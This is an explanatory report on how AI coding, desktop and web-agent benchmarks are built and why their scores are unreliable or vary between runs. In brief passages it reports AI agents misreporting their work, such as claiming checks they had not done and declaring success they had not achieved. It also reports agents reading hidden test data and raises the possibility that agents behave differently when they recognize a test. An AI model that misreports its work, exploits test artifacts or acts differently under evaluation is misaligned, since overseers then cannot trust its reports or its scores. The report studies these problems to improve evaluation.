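A project's maintainers are better placed than any test to judge whether a patch is good enough. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents used five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether they would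 merge it and gave a reason if they would not.

METR also included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Their standards may have changed since, or they may disagree about what is good enough. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

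Maintainers rejected some of the patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check, so the result doesn't mean that half of them left the bug in place. METR also found patches that broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR suspects that better prompting would remove many of the problems and doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

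The other 31 patches, which covered 27 issues, had failed the tests. The maintainers found a patch worth accepting for only one of those issues. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct fixes. The maintainers could reject a working patch for its style, so METR's count leaves out some correct solutions. OpenAI had also picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. And 27 issues are too few to settle the matter, since one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

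### Found tasks and purpose-written ones

OpenAI attributes the faults to where the tasks come from. People write issues and pull requests for each other, often during a long exchange between a contributor and the maintainers, so the description, the final code and the tests don't always match. The tests are meant to check one particular change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

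Vague requests are part of a programmer's job, so a benchmark with perfectly clear instructions would be unrealistic. That is a good reason to keep tasks in which the agent has to study the code to work out what a user wants. It is a poor reason to keep the pylint task, because a contributor to pylint could have asked which name the maintainers preferred, or learned it from their review, and the agent can do neither.

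The better argument for using existing changes is that they take less time and money to turn into tasks. BenchMeUp needed an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 in model fees per task, while Cognition, which makes programming agents, says its purpose-written benchmark of 150 tasks took more than 40 hours per task. Of BenchMeUp's 198 tasks, 180 met all of Bouzenia and Pradel's criteria, but the researchers still advise users to inspect a sample. In two of the 40 tasks they checked by hand, the agent had written its own problem description instead of copying the issue.

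More tasks make a score more precise. At a score of 50%, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 9 points either way with 113 tasks and less than 4 with 731. But adding tasks doesn't correct faults that all push the score the same way. If the tests for a quarter of the tasks reject every correct solution, even a perfect agent will score 75%, however many tasks there are.

Testers could also drop the faulty repository tasks and keep the rest. Without the 249 that OpenAI's engineers judged broken, SWE-Bench Pro would still have 482 public tasks, more than four times as many as some purpose-written benchmarks. The auditors did not closely examine 445 of those, so some may still be faulty.

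A benchmark with many tasks can also draw them from only a few projects. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come from only 11 repositories. James Shi of the start-up Datacurve contrasted the benchmark with his company's DeepSWE, which has a median of one task per repository, in a talk written up by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026). Knowing one project well gives an agent little advantage on DeepSWE.

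### FrontierCode

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark for 36 repositories that they help maintain. Some tasks draw on a series of existing, related pull requests, and others on newly written free-form requests.

The developers checked their graders for both kinds of fault. Each author tried to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference and checked that it passed. For complex tasks, a language model adjusts the tests to fit the names and wording in the agent's code. That would deal with the get_annotation problem, but the model might also change a test so much that a wrong solution passes.

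FrontierCode also grades quality. Some requirements are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them, and failing any one gives a score of zero. Other criteria, such as readability, only change the score of a patch that passes all the blockers. Tests that the agent writes must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. Language models judge style.

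This can become contentious. In one published task, the agent has to create a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the same stream. The user sees the same output, but the patch fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues object that a later change to LOG_WARNING could send the first line somewhere else and split the message.

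Many maintainers would agree with them. But the task description doesn't say how to print the later lines. Lu and colleagues deliberately keep their descriptions about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's because they expect a capable agent to infer what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would. This requirement is much easier to infer than the name get_annotation, but both depend on someone's view of what a good programmer should guess. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Without access to the tasks, readers can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from bad code and how much from demanding graders.

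Cognition keeps its benchmark's tasks private to avoid contamination. In the company's announcement, Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in it they use the same figure for all wrong verdicts, including correct solutions that fail. The figure is Cognition's estimate for its own benchmark, and the company also sells a coding agent, Devin, that competes on such tests.

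### DeepSWE

Datacurve took the opposite approach and published its benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes it as 113 tasks in 91 active repositories and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. It also wrote a grader for each task that checks what the software does, so agents can choose their own design.

Because the tasks and graders are public, an outsider could test them within days of the release. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution through its own grader, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first, all 113 failed because the testing machine lacked an add-on for Docker, the software that runs the containers. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

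Kim could not tell whether those four tasks were broken, had tests that pass and fail at random, or were affected by changes in outside software. Kim also searched one project for an existing version of its task and found none, which supports the originality claim for one of the 113 tasks.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced repairs in June. The company addressed two of the three causes Kim had suggested by removing unreliable tests and fixing some tasks in which outside packages had changed. It also searched all the projects for work resembling its tasks and found none as of 5 June. It now grades in a fresh container that receives only the agent's code changes. The report lists every required test by name, so an agent can no longer pass by making a test disappear.

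Datacurve describes the new scores as close to the old ones, and scores changed by less than four points for most of the ten configurations it ran on both versions. But Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%, and GPT-5.5 at its medium setting rose from 48% to 54%. These gains may be due partly to chance and partly to the repairs.

Four failures in 113 is a much lower rate than the 30% OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, but the two figures measure different things, because Kim's check finds only tasks whose own reference solution fails. It would have passed both the pylint task and the SymPy task, whose reference solutions satisfy every test. To find in DeepSWE the kind of faults those two tasks have, reviewers would have to compare each instruction with its tests and try other solutions, both correct and incorrect.

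## How can a real desktop or website become a repeatable test?

A code repository includes its history, so a benchmark builder can restore the code from before a fix and reuse the tests its developers wrote. Desktops and websites usually come with no such history or tests, so the builder has to create the starting point, write the grader, and deal with things that keep changing outside the test.

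### One desktop task from start to finish

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, turned everyday computer jobs into 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The agent works in ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. In one task, a user asks it to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet with recent transactions, which it has to read from pictures of receipts. A run goes like this:

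1. The harness restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of the computer's complete state.
2. A setup script downloads the spreadsheet and the receipts, then opens the spreadsheet.
3. The agent gets the instruction and a screenshot. It answers with a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen, and gets a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the job finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.
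4. The grading script brings the spreadsheet window to the front, saves the file and copies it out of the virtual machine. It then compares certain cells with those in a reference spreadsheet.

Only the final file counts, so the agent can enter the transactions in any order. When the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie store instead. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 grading functions and spent about two hours per task on grading, twice as long as they spent setting up the starting state.

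A separate snapshot for every task could replace the setup scripts, but each snapshot would take up gigabytes. A shared snapshot with a short script for each task needs far less space.

OSWorld's reference files are public and its virtual machine has internet access, so an agent could in principle download the finished spreadsheet. When Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark, it knew of no agent that had done this.

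### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot lets every run start with the same operating system, program versions, settings and files. The websites the agent visits, the date and the speed of the computer running the virtual machine can still differ between runs.

Xie and colleagues planned for some of this. If a task asks for a paper's citation count, the grading script looks up the current number. But the script then depends on the same website as the agent, and a new page layout can break the script.

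By July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and other users had reported about 300 problems with the OSWorld benchmark. The University of Hong Kong group behind it had about ten people spend two months fixing them, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The group had already spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before their first release.

| What went wrong | Example | Repair |
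|---|---|---|
| A page changed | Apple altered the web address of its product comparison page | Graders accept approximate matches |
| A site blocked the agent | The ticket seller SeatGeek turned away automated visitors | The task uses another ticket seller |
| A date or place became unavailable | Nobody could reserve the venue named in the task | A different venue and longer booking periods |
| Setup ran too early | A script pressed keys before the word processor had loaded | The script waits until the file is open |
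| Task files would not download | Google Drive blocked downloads when demand was high | The files are now on Hugging Face |

A slow computer can make a task impossible, as with the early key presses. The user asks the agent to paste a picture "where my cursor is located", which should be the ninth line of a document. To put the cursor there, the setup script pressed the down arrow eight times in about a tenth of a second. On the cloud computers XLANG Lab used, LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time. If the script pressed the keys before the document was ready, the cursor was in the wrong place when the agent started, and an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

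Some of the reported faults were unrelated to change. In one task, the agent had to join two data files, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row, so the grader now accepts any sensible answer.

Eight *OSWorld* tasks use Google Drive and may still fail during setup when the computer's internet address changes. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab lets testers either configure these tasks by hand or leave them out. If a tester does neither, setup failures could lower the agent's score by about two percentage points.

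Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark after these repairs. One reviewer categorized all 361 tasks that don't use Google Drive, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They estimated that about 10% of tasks still depended on live data from the internet. In one, the agent has to use TripAdvisor to find the cheapest New York hotel for the following weekend, and the grader looks for items at exact positions in the page's code. A redesign of the site could make this task impossible to pass.

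About 10% of tasks had serious errors. In one, the user asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the grader also requires a noon pickup, which the user never mentions. In another, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but the grader accepts any reduction, even one that makes the text unreadable.

Such errors matter more as scores rise, as with SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified by June 2026. However, some of the errors make a task easier, and XLANG Lab has kept correcting the benchmark.

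### Live websites or copies

Testers can see how an agent copes with the web by sending it to real sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues for this because real sites are more complex and varied than any imitation. Testers also don't have to build anything, and they can include hundreds of sites.

The drawback is that the test goes out of date. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on 137 websites. One found that 12% of the tasks it sampled had expired within a year, and the other found that nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two years. Even at the lower rate, an agent that could do 80% of the tasks at first would score about 70% a year later if testers counted expired tasks as failures. A newer agent with that score might look worse than the old one even though it was just as good.

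Testers can check that tasks on live sites still work just before a run. *WebFactory* (2026) did this by hand for each of its 90 live-site tasks within the 24 hours before the test. This makes it fair to compare agents tested at the same time, but it doesn't help with a comparison a year later, when prices, stock and page designs have changed. Sites may also show an agent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, and *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that such defences will become stricter.

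*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided these problems by using websites that the researchers ran themselves. They set up an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a shop-management system. All four run the kind of open-source software that real sites use, with data imported from real sites. The 812 tasks include deleting a scammer's reviews and finding out when the user last bought shampoo. Because the researchers control the sites, the grader can check the databases directly to see whether a review is gone.

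Testers who host their own copy of a site can also reset it between runs. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) points out that if one agent changes a user's profile, the next agent will find it changed unless the tester first restores the site's containers. On a live site, a tester might have to undo every purchase and post by hand, and some actions can't be undone.

A copy of a website can also record data that the real site would not make available. The imitation sites in *WebPageBench* (2026) log every action, and the grader checks the log for particular entries. Suppose an agent emails a document to the wrong person, then deletes the message and sends it correctly. A grader that checks only the final mailbox might pass this, but a log would show the mistake. The log also showed that agents declared success far more often than they achieved it.

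### What a copy loses

Yuan, Yin and colleagues argue that agents may do better on copies of websites than on the real web, because the copies usually have no advertisements that cover the page, no requests to accept cookies and no slow connections. WebForge builds these nuisances into the files of websites written by AI models, so every agent meets the same ones.

An experiment in the original OSWorld study suggests that the layout of the screen can affect an agent's success rate. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent succeeded about 51% of the time. When they moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with unrelated programs, the rate fell to between 15% and 37%. They had chosen tasks on which agents did well, so some of the drop may only mean that the first runs were lucky. The experiment dates from 2024, and newer agents may handle a cluttered screen better.

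Copies also lose variety. WebArena has four main sites, and an agent that does well on a few sites may do badly on others. According to Yuan, Yin and colleagues, the agent Browser Use had a reported score of about 90% on WebVoyager, which covers 15 live sites, but only 30% on a benchmark with 136. People also graded the agent's results on the larger benchmark more strictly, so variety explains only part of the gap.

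The best test of a copied site would give the same agents the same tasks on the copy and on the real site. *WebChoreArena* (2025) comes fairly close. It tests three models on WebArena's copied sites and on 70 different tasks on real sites. GPT-5 solved 48.3% on the copies and 31.4% on the real sites, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36.8% and 24.3%. GPT-4o did slightly better on the real sites, at 5.7% compared with 3.4%. The models ranked in the same order both times, although GPT-5's lead over Gemini on the real sites was only five tasks. The two stronger models' lower scores on the real sites don't prove that the copies are too easy, because the tasks were different.

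### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's next benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), moved most of the web work onto copies of websites. Its 108 tasks use real desktop programs and 31 websites hosted by the testers. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld.

In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned company portal. It needs the company's rules from a PDF, receipts from an email account, charges from a bank's website and personal details from an earlier claim. These sources have to agree where the task requires it, so the builders prepare them all for one fictional user. They could not have put this person's history into a real bank's website.

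Before a run, the setup script loads each site's starting data, such as messages, account records and earlier forms, from a file. A browser cookie identifies each agent, and the site keeps a separate set of data for each cookie, so several agents can use one copy of the site at once without seeing each other's changes. To reset the site for one agent, the tester replaces that agent's data and deletes its uploads.

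The builders can also change the situation during a run. In a purchasing task, the manager posts budget rules in a team chat. While the agent is filling in the order, new messages make an exception for one item and then raise the budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that doesn't check the chat again will submit the wrong order. In a few other tasks, the agent can ask a simulated user for missing information. Another language model plays this user and has only the information the builders gave it.

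At the end, the grader reads each site's data and the finished files and checks an average of 27 points per task. The agent can satisfy them in any order, and the benchmark reports full and partial success. Scripts check most points. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits the occasion, which make up 11.5% of the total score. Four candidate judge models each agreed with human decisions at least 93% of the time on sample results from 20 tasks.

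Two people completed each task to make sure it was possible, and the team ran several agents on it to find faults in the grader. Reviewers looked for undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures. For example, if a user asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, a driving route will pass too.

These precautions do not make runs fully repeatable. The agent can search the open web, which can change between runs. Different testers may also choose different models as judge and simulated user. OSWorld 2.0 used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the same release of the tasks, virtual machine and websites, but with Qwen3.7-Plus in both roles and as the agent. The effect on scores is unknown. It could be larger for full success than for partial scores, because one wrong judgement can turn a complete task into an incomplete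 one.

The team also warns that agents could learn to exploit features that only the test sites have. Reviewers found that the agent had read hidden data from a program or website in about 14% of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Such data would probably be harder to get from a real bank.

### Environments built by AI agents

Building environments by hand takes so long that most benchmarks cover only a few programs. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used AI agents to build environments for 200 applications, including medical imaging tools and business software.

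Each environment consists of a settings file and three scripts. The first script installs the program, the second adds data and settings, and the third prepares a particular task. Aggarwal and colleagues prefer scripts to hand-made snapshots because people can read them, track changes and reuse the first two for every task in the same program. But outside software changes over time, so testers who want a fixed result still need to save a snapshot after running the scripts.

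When the researchers simply asked a strong agent to build an environment, it often stopped too early. It used placeholder data, left the program on its setup screen, or claimed to have checked things it had not. So they added a second agent to audit the work. The builder has to supply screenshots and logs, and the auditor compares them with a checklist, inspects the scripts and can run the environment itself. Its criticisms go back to the builder, and the cycle repeats. Builders also write down what they learn, which helps later builders avoid the same mistakes.

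The setup scripts also help with grading. In one task, the agent has to use the program to work out a drone company's total flying time in October 2023. The script creates two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, along with others from the wrong month or company. The grader can then check the agent's answer against the known total of 135 minutes.

The method produced more than 12,000 tasks, most of them written by a cheaper model that imitated a few good examples. An automatic check compared each task's opening screen with its instruction. This catches a missing file, but it doesn't prove that anyone can complete the task. The researchers checked only a harder set of 200 by hand. WebForge's automatic check goes further by carrying out the intended solution in a browser, and about a quarter of its 1,260 generated tasks failed.

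*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically built 244 website copies from the addresses of real sites, with almost 13,000 tasks. This could restore much of the variety that hand-built copies lack. The OSWorld 2.0 team found AI less useful for writing tasks. The models' proposals had unrealistic files, combined unrelated steps and didn't account for other valid solutions, so the team used them only for ideas.

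### Real software, real work and real disorder

Builders often call a benchmark realistic without saying which part is real. A benchmark can have software that people use, tasks that people need done, or conditions as untidy as an office's, and it can have any one of these without the others.

| Benchmark | Software | Work | Disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Real open-source web software | Web errands that take a person about half a minute | Little |
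| OSWorld | Real desktop programs and some live sites | Office and computer jobs of about two minutes | Programs already open, changing websites, vague requests |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Real desktop programs, mostly imitation websites | Long jobs across several programs | Conflicting records, new messages, a moving pop-up |
| Gym-Anything | Real programs that can run in isolation | AI-written tasks modelled on many occupations | Some real data with its usual flaws |
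| WebForge | Websites written by AI models | AI-written tasks in seven areas | Added pop-ups, cookie requests and delays |

Using real software can limit which kinds of work a benchmark covers. Aggarwal and colleagues started with about 16,600 applications that people use in their jobs, but only about 3,400 were suitable. The others had requirements such as a paid licence, an online account or special equipment. The researchers replaced each of these with the most similar suitable program, which may work quite differently from the one an employee would use.

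Agents don't have to use real software the way people do. Epoch AI estimated that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld tasks with only a terminal, and that scripts could replace much of the graphical work in another 30%. For example, a few lines of Python can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with the values above them. A higher OSWorld score may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of a screen and mouse.

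Models can differ widely in how much they use the visible interface. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 made substantial use of it in 29 of 108 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 87. Whether bypassing the interface is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants a correct spreadsheet may not care how the agent made it, but someone who wants to know whether the agent could use a program that scripts can't control needs a stricter test. Gym-Anything gives no points to an agent that edits the data files directly, whereas OSWorld accepts any method that produces the right result.

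Disorder can also be hard to tell apart from a badly written task. One OSWorld task is to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the request was hopelessly unclear, and the other thought the intended meaning was clear enough. An assistant at work could ask which was meant. If the test includes a simulated user, the agent can ask too, so the builder can keep the vague request without making the agent guess.

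### Tests of behaviour

Realistic environments also help testers learn how an agent behaves. OSWorld 2.0 includes checks for harmful side effects. In one task, a software project contains a fake secret key, which the agent leaks if it publishes the project without removing the key.

The result is hard to interpret if the agent can tell it is being tested. It might be more careful than it would be in real work, or less careful, since leaking a fake key harms nobody. Suppose an agent leaks keys in 10% of ordinary jobs but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 70% of the test runs, the testers will see a leak in only 3% of runs.

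Copies of websites give agents many clues that they are in a test. OSWorld 2.0 calls its email service MailHub and its bank VaultBank, partly to keep agents from going to the real Gmail and partly to avoid trademark and phishing problems. The team did not measure how often agents recognized the copies as a test, so its safety results can't show whether recognizing the test changed the agents' behavior.

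Testers could run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and compare the agents' behaviour. A difference would show that the signs affect behaviour. If the agents behaved the same way in both, they might be ignoring the signs or might have recognized both versions as tests. Their written reasoning could help testers tell which, but only if the agents mention their suspicions.

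## Why does the same agent get different scores on the same test?

A test that restores the same files before every run and avoids websites that change can still give the same agent different scores. The model's partly random choices, the computing resources and the harness can all change the result. A score also depends on which tasks the builders happened to choose, although repeating the test doesn't reveal this.

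### Chance in the model's output

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one, so the same request should always get the same answer.

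Even when a model is set to always choose the most likely token, it often gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers as they add them and the rounding depends on the order. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again would give 100, but adding the two small numbers first would give 101. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the order varies because a server processes many users' requests together and splits up the additions differently depending on the number of requests. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's probability. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model chooses.

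Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Testers can make this change only for models they run themselves.

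A different word can matter more in an agent's run than in a short answer, because the agent's later steps depend on everything it has already written and on the results of its commands. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a Django task, in which the agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. The agent then wrote in one run that it would search for the class, and in the other that it would check Django's source code.

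In the first run, the agent guessed which file it needed and searched only that file. The guess was right, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file. In the second run, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

Two runs of the same task nearly always diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the first difference typically came within the first 1% of the transcript. For one agent, setting the temperature to 0 only moved the median first difference from token 5 to token 56.

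Most of these differences don't change the result. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that developers had rated hardest, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. Between two such runs, a median of 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. On 445 easier tasks, repeated with one model in every harness, 6% to 8% switched. The switches mostly cancelled out, so the total score changed less.

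### How far a score moves between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs by testing three models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, an agent using the model Devstral-2 at temperature 0 scored anywhere from 60.6% to 66.6%.

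The standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from their average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. It was no smaller at temperature 0 and sometimes larger, though the increases may be chance because ten runs give only a rough estimate. DeepSWE-preview also averaged only 20.4% at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature in the same harness. Lowering the temperature may therefore weaken an agent without making its scores steadier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against adjusting the temperature to get steadier scores and recommends repeated attempts instead.

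The size of the scatter depends on how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and the agent's chances of solving them are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The average score over many runs is the average of these chances. If success on one task doesn't affect success on another, then:

standard deviation of one run's score = √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n

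A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the sum, because p(1 − p) is then zero. A task that it solves half the time adds the most, 0.25.

A hypothetical agent always solves 300 of 500 tasks, solves each of another 100 half the time and never solves the other 100. On average it solves 350, or 70%. The variance is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point. The best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 3 points apart. If the tester averages m runs, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√m points, or about 0.45 points for five runs.

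Real agents also pass some tasks only some of the time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one agent on 32 test situations. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The formula can understate the scatter because it treats the tasks as independent. If the connection to the model slows down for an hour, the agent may fail many tasks together.

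Scores vary more between runs on small benchmarks. If the invented benchmark had the same mixture of tasks but only 50 of them, the standard deviation would be 3.2 points instead of 1. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes two evaluations of the same trained model on several benchmarks. On most of them, the two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but on one with 50 tasks they differed by about 11 points.

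Scores can vary by a few points between runs without changing the ranking much. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested eight agents on making programs run faster over three rounds, and the standard deviation of each agent's score was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents close to each other in the ranking changed places.

A grader that relies on a language model can also add random variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a model judge the same saved transcripts three times, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two agents. Complete new runs of the same two agents gave 1.21 and 0.70 points, so the judge may account for much of the variation. Testers can check this without rerunning the agents by grading one set of transcripts more than once.

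### Solved at least once, or solved every time

An average of 70% doesn't tell a user whether trying again would help. Two further measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, also averaged over tasks. If p is the agent's chance of solving a task in one attempt, the formulas are:

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

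pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

For each of the 100 uncertain tasks in the invented case, the agent has a 1/32 chance of failing all five attempts. It therefore solves about 97 of them at least once, and pass@5 is 396.9 out of 500, or 79.4%. It solves about three of them on all five attempts, so pass^5 is 60.6%.

Another agent could have the same average score but behave very differently. The table compares the first agent with one that has a 70% chance of solving each task.

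| | 100 uncertain tasks | 70% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (pass@1) | 70% | 70% |
| Standard deviation of one run | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| Solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) | 79.4% | 99.8% |
| Solved in all five attempts (pass^5) | 60.6% | 16.8% |

The second agent is better for someone who can check the results and try again, while the first is better for someone who needs the same job done correctly every day. For a test of dangerous abilities, pass@k is often more relevant, because an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success.

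Testers don't know the true chances, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose two of those runs. In 15 of the 45 pairs both runs failed, and in 6 both succeeded. The estimates for this task are therefore 30/45 (67%) for pass@2 and 6/45 (13%) for pass^2. In general, if c of m runs succeed and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are:

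pass@k for one task = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The tester then averages over all tasks. This needs at least k runs, and more give a steadier estimate.

The gaps can be large. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in the harness used to train it, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 was more consistent in the other harness, with 63.5% per attempt, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. A company that reports its pass@5 next to a rival's pass@1 can appear to have a much better agent, so every score has to be reported with its value of k.

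### Memory and processing power

Running a test more times won't correct for a difference in computing resources, because the difference shifts every score in the same direction. Anthropic noticed such a difference when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The service behind the leaderboard let containers briefly exceed that amount, but Anthropic's system treated it as both the guaranteed share and the absolute limit, so a brief rise in memory use could shut a container down. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of such infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

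Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

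Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but raised the score by less than about 2 points, which could be chance. Most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway.

Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, those attempts would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents doing things the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test programs. One task that benefited was compile-compcert, which requires the agent to build a large piece of software.

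Tight resource limits therefore favour agents that work economically, and loose limits favour agents that can make use of a powerful computer. Either can be reasonable to test, but the two scores aren't comparable. Anthropic suggests giving each task a guaranteed minimum and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later used Anthropic's method to set its resources.

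The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each, five times the usual memory raised Anthropic's score by only 1.54 points. Those tasks need less memory, so fewer agents reach the limit. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the testers have published and matched their set-ups.

### The harness and the clock

Differences between harnesses can be much larger. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and in the benchmark's standard harness, Terminus-2. The largest drop from Codex to Terminus-2 was 29.9 points, with GPT-5.4 mini, while the larger GPT-5.4 dropped by about 20 points.

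Most of the gap came from differences in speed. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the usual time, the gap for GPT-5.4 closed and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to about 5 points. With Terminus-2, the models could solve most of the same tasks but often didn't finish in time. Across all the agents on this benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts had run out of time.

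The usual time limits measure something useful if a user needs quick results, but they also make the score depend on the speed of the connection to the model. An agent that normally finishes in 14 minutes under a 15-minute limit will fail whenever the model's replies take 10% longer.

Other comparisons also found large gaps between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports an 18-point gap for MiniMax M3 on Terminal-Bench 2, averaged over four attempts. No harness in that study was best for every model.

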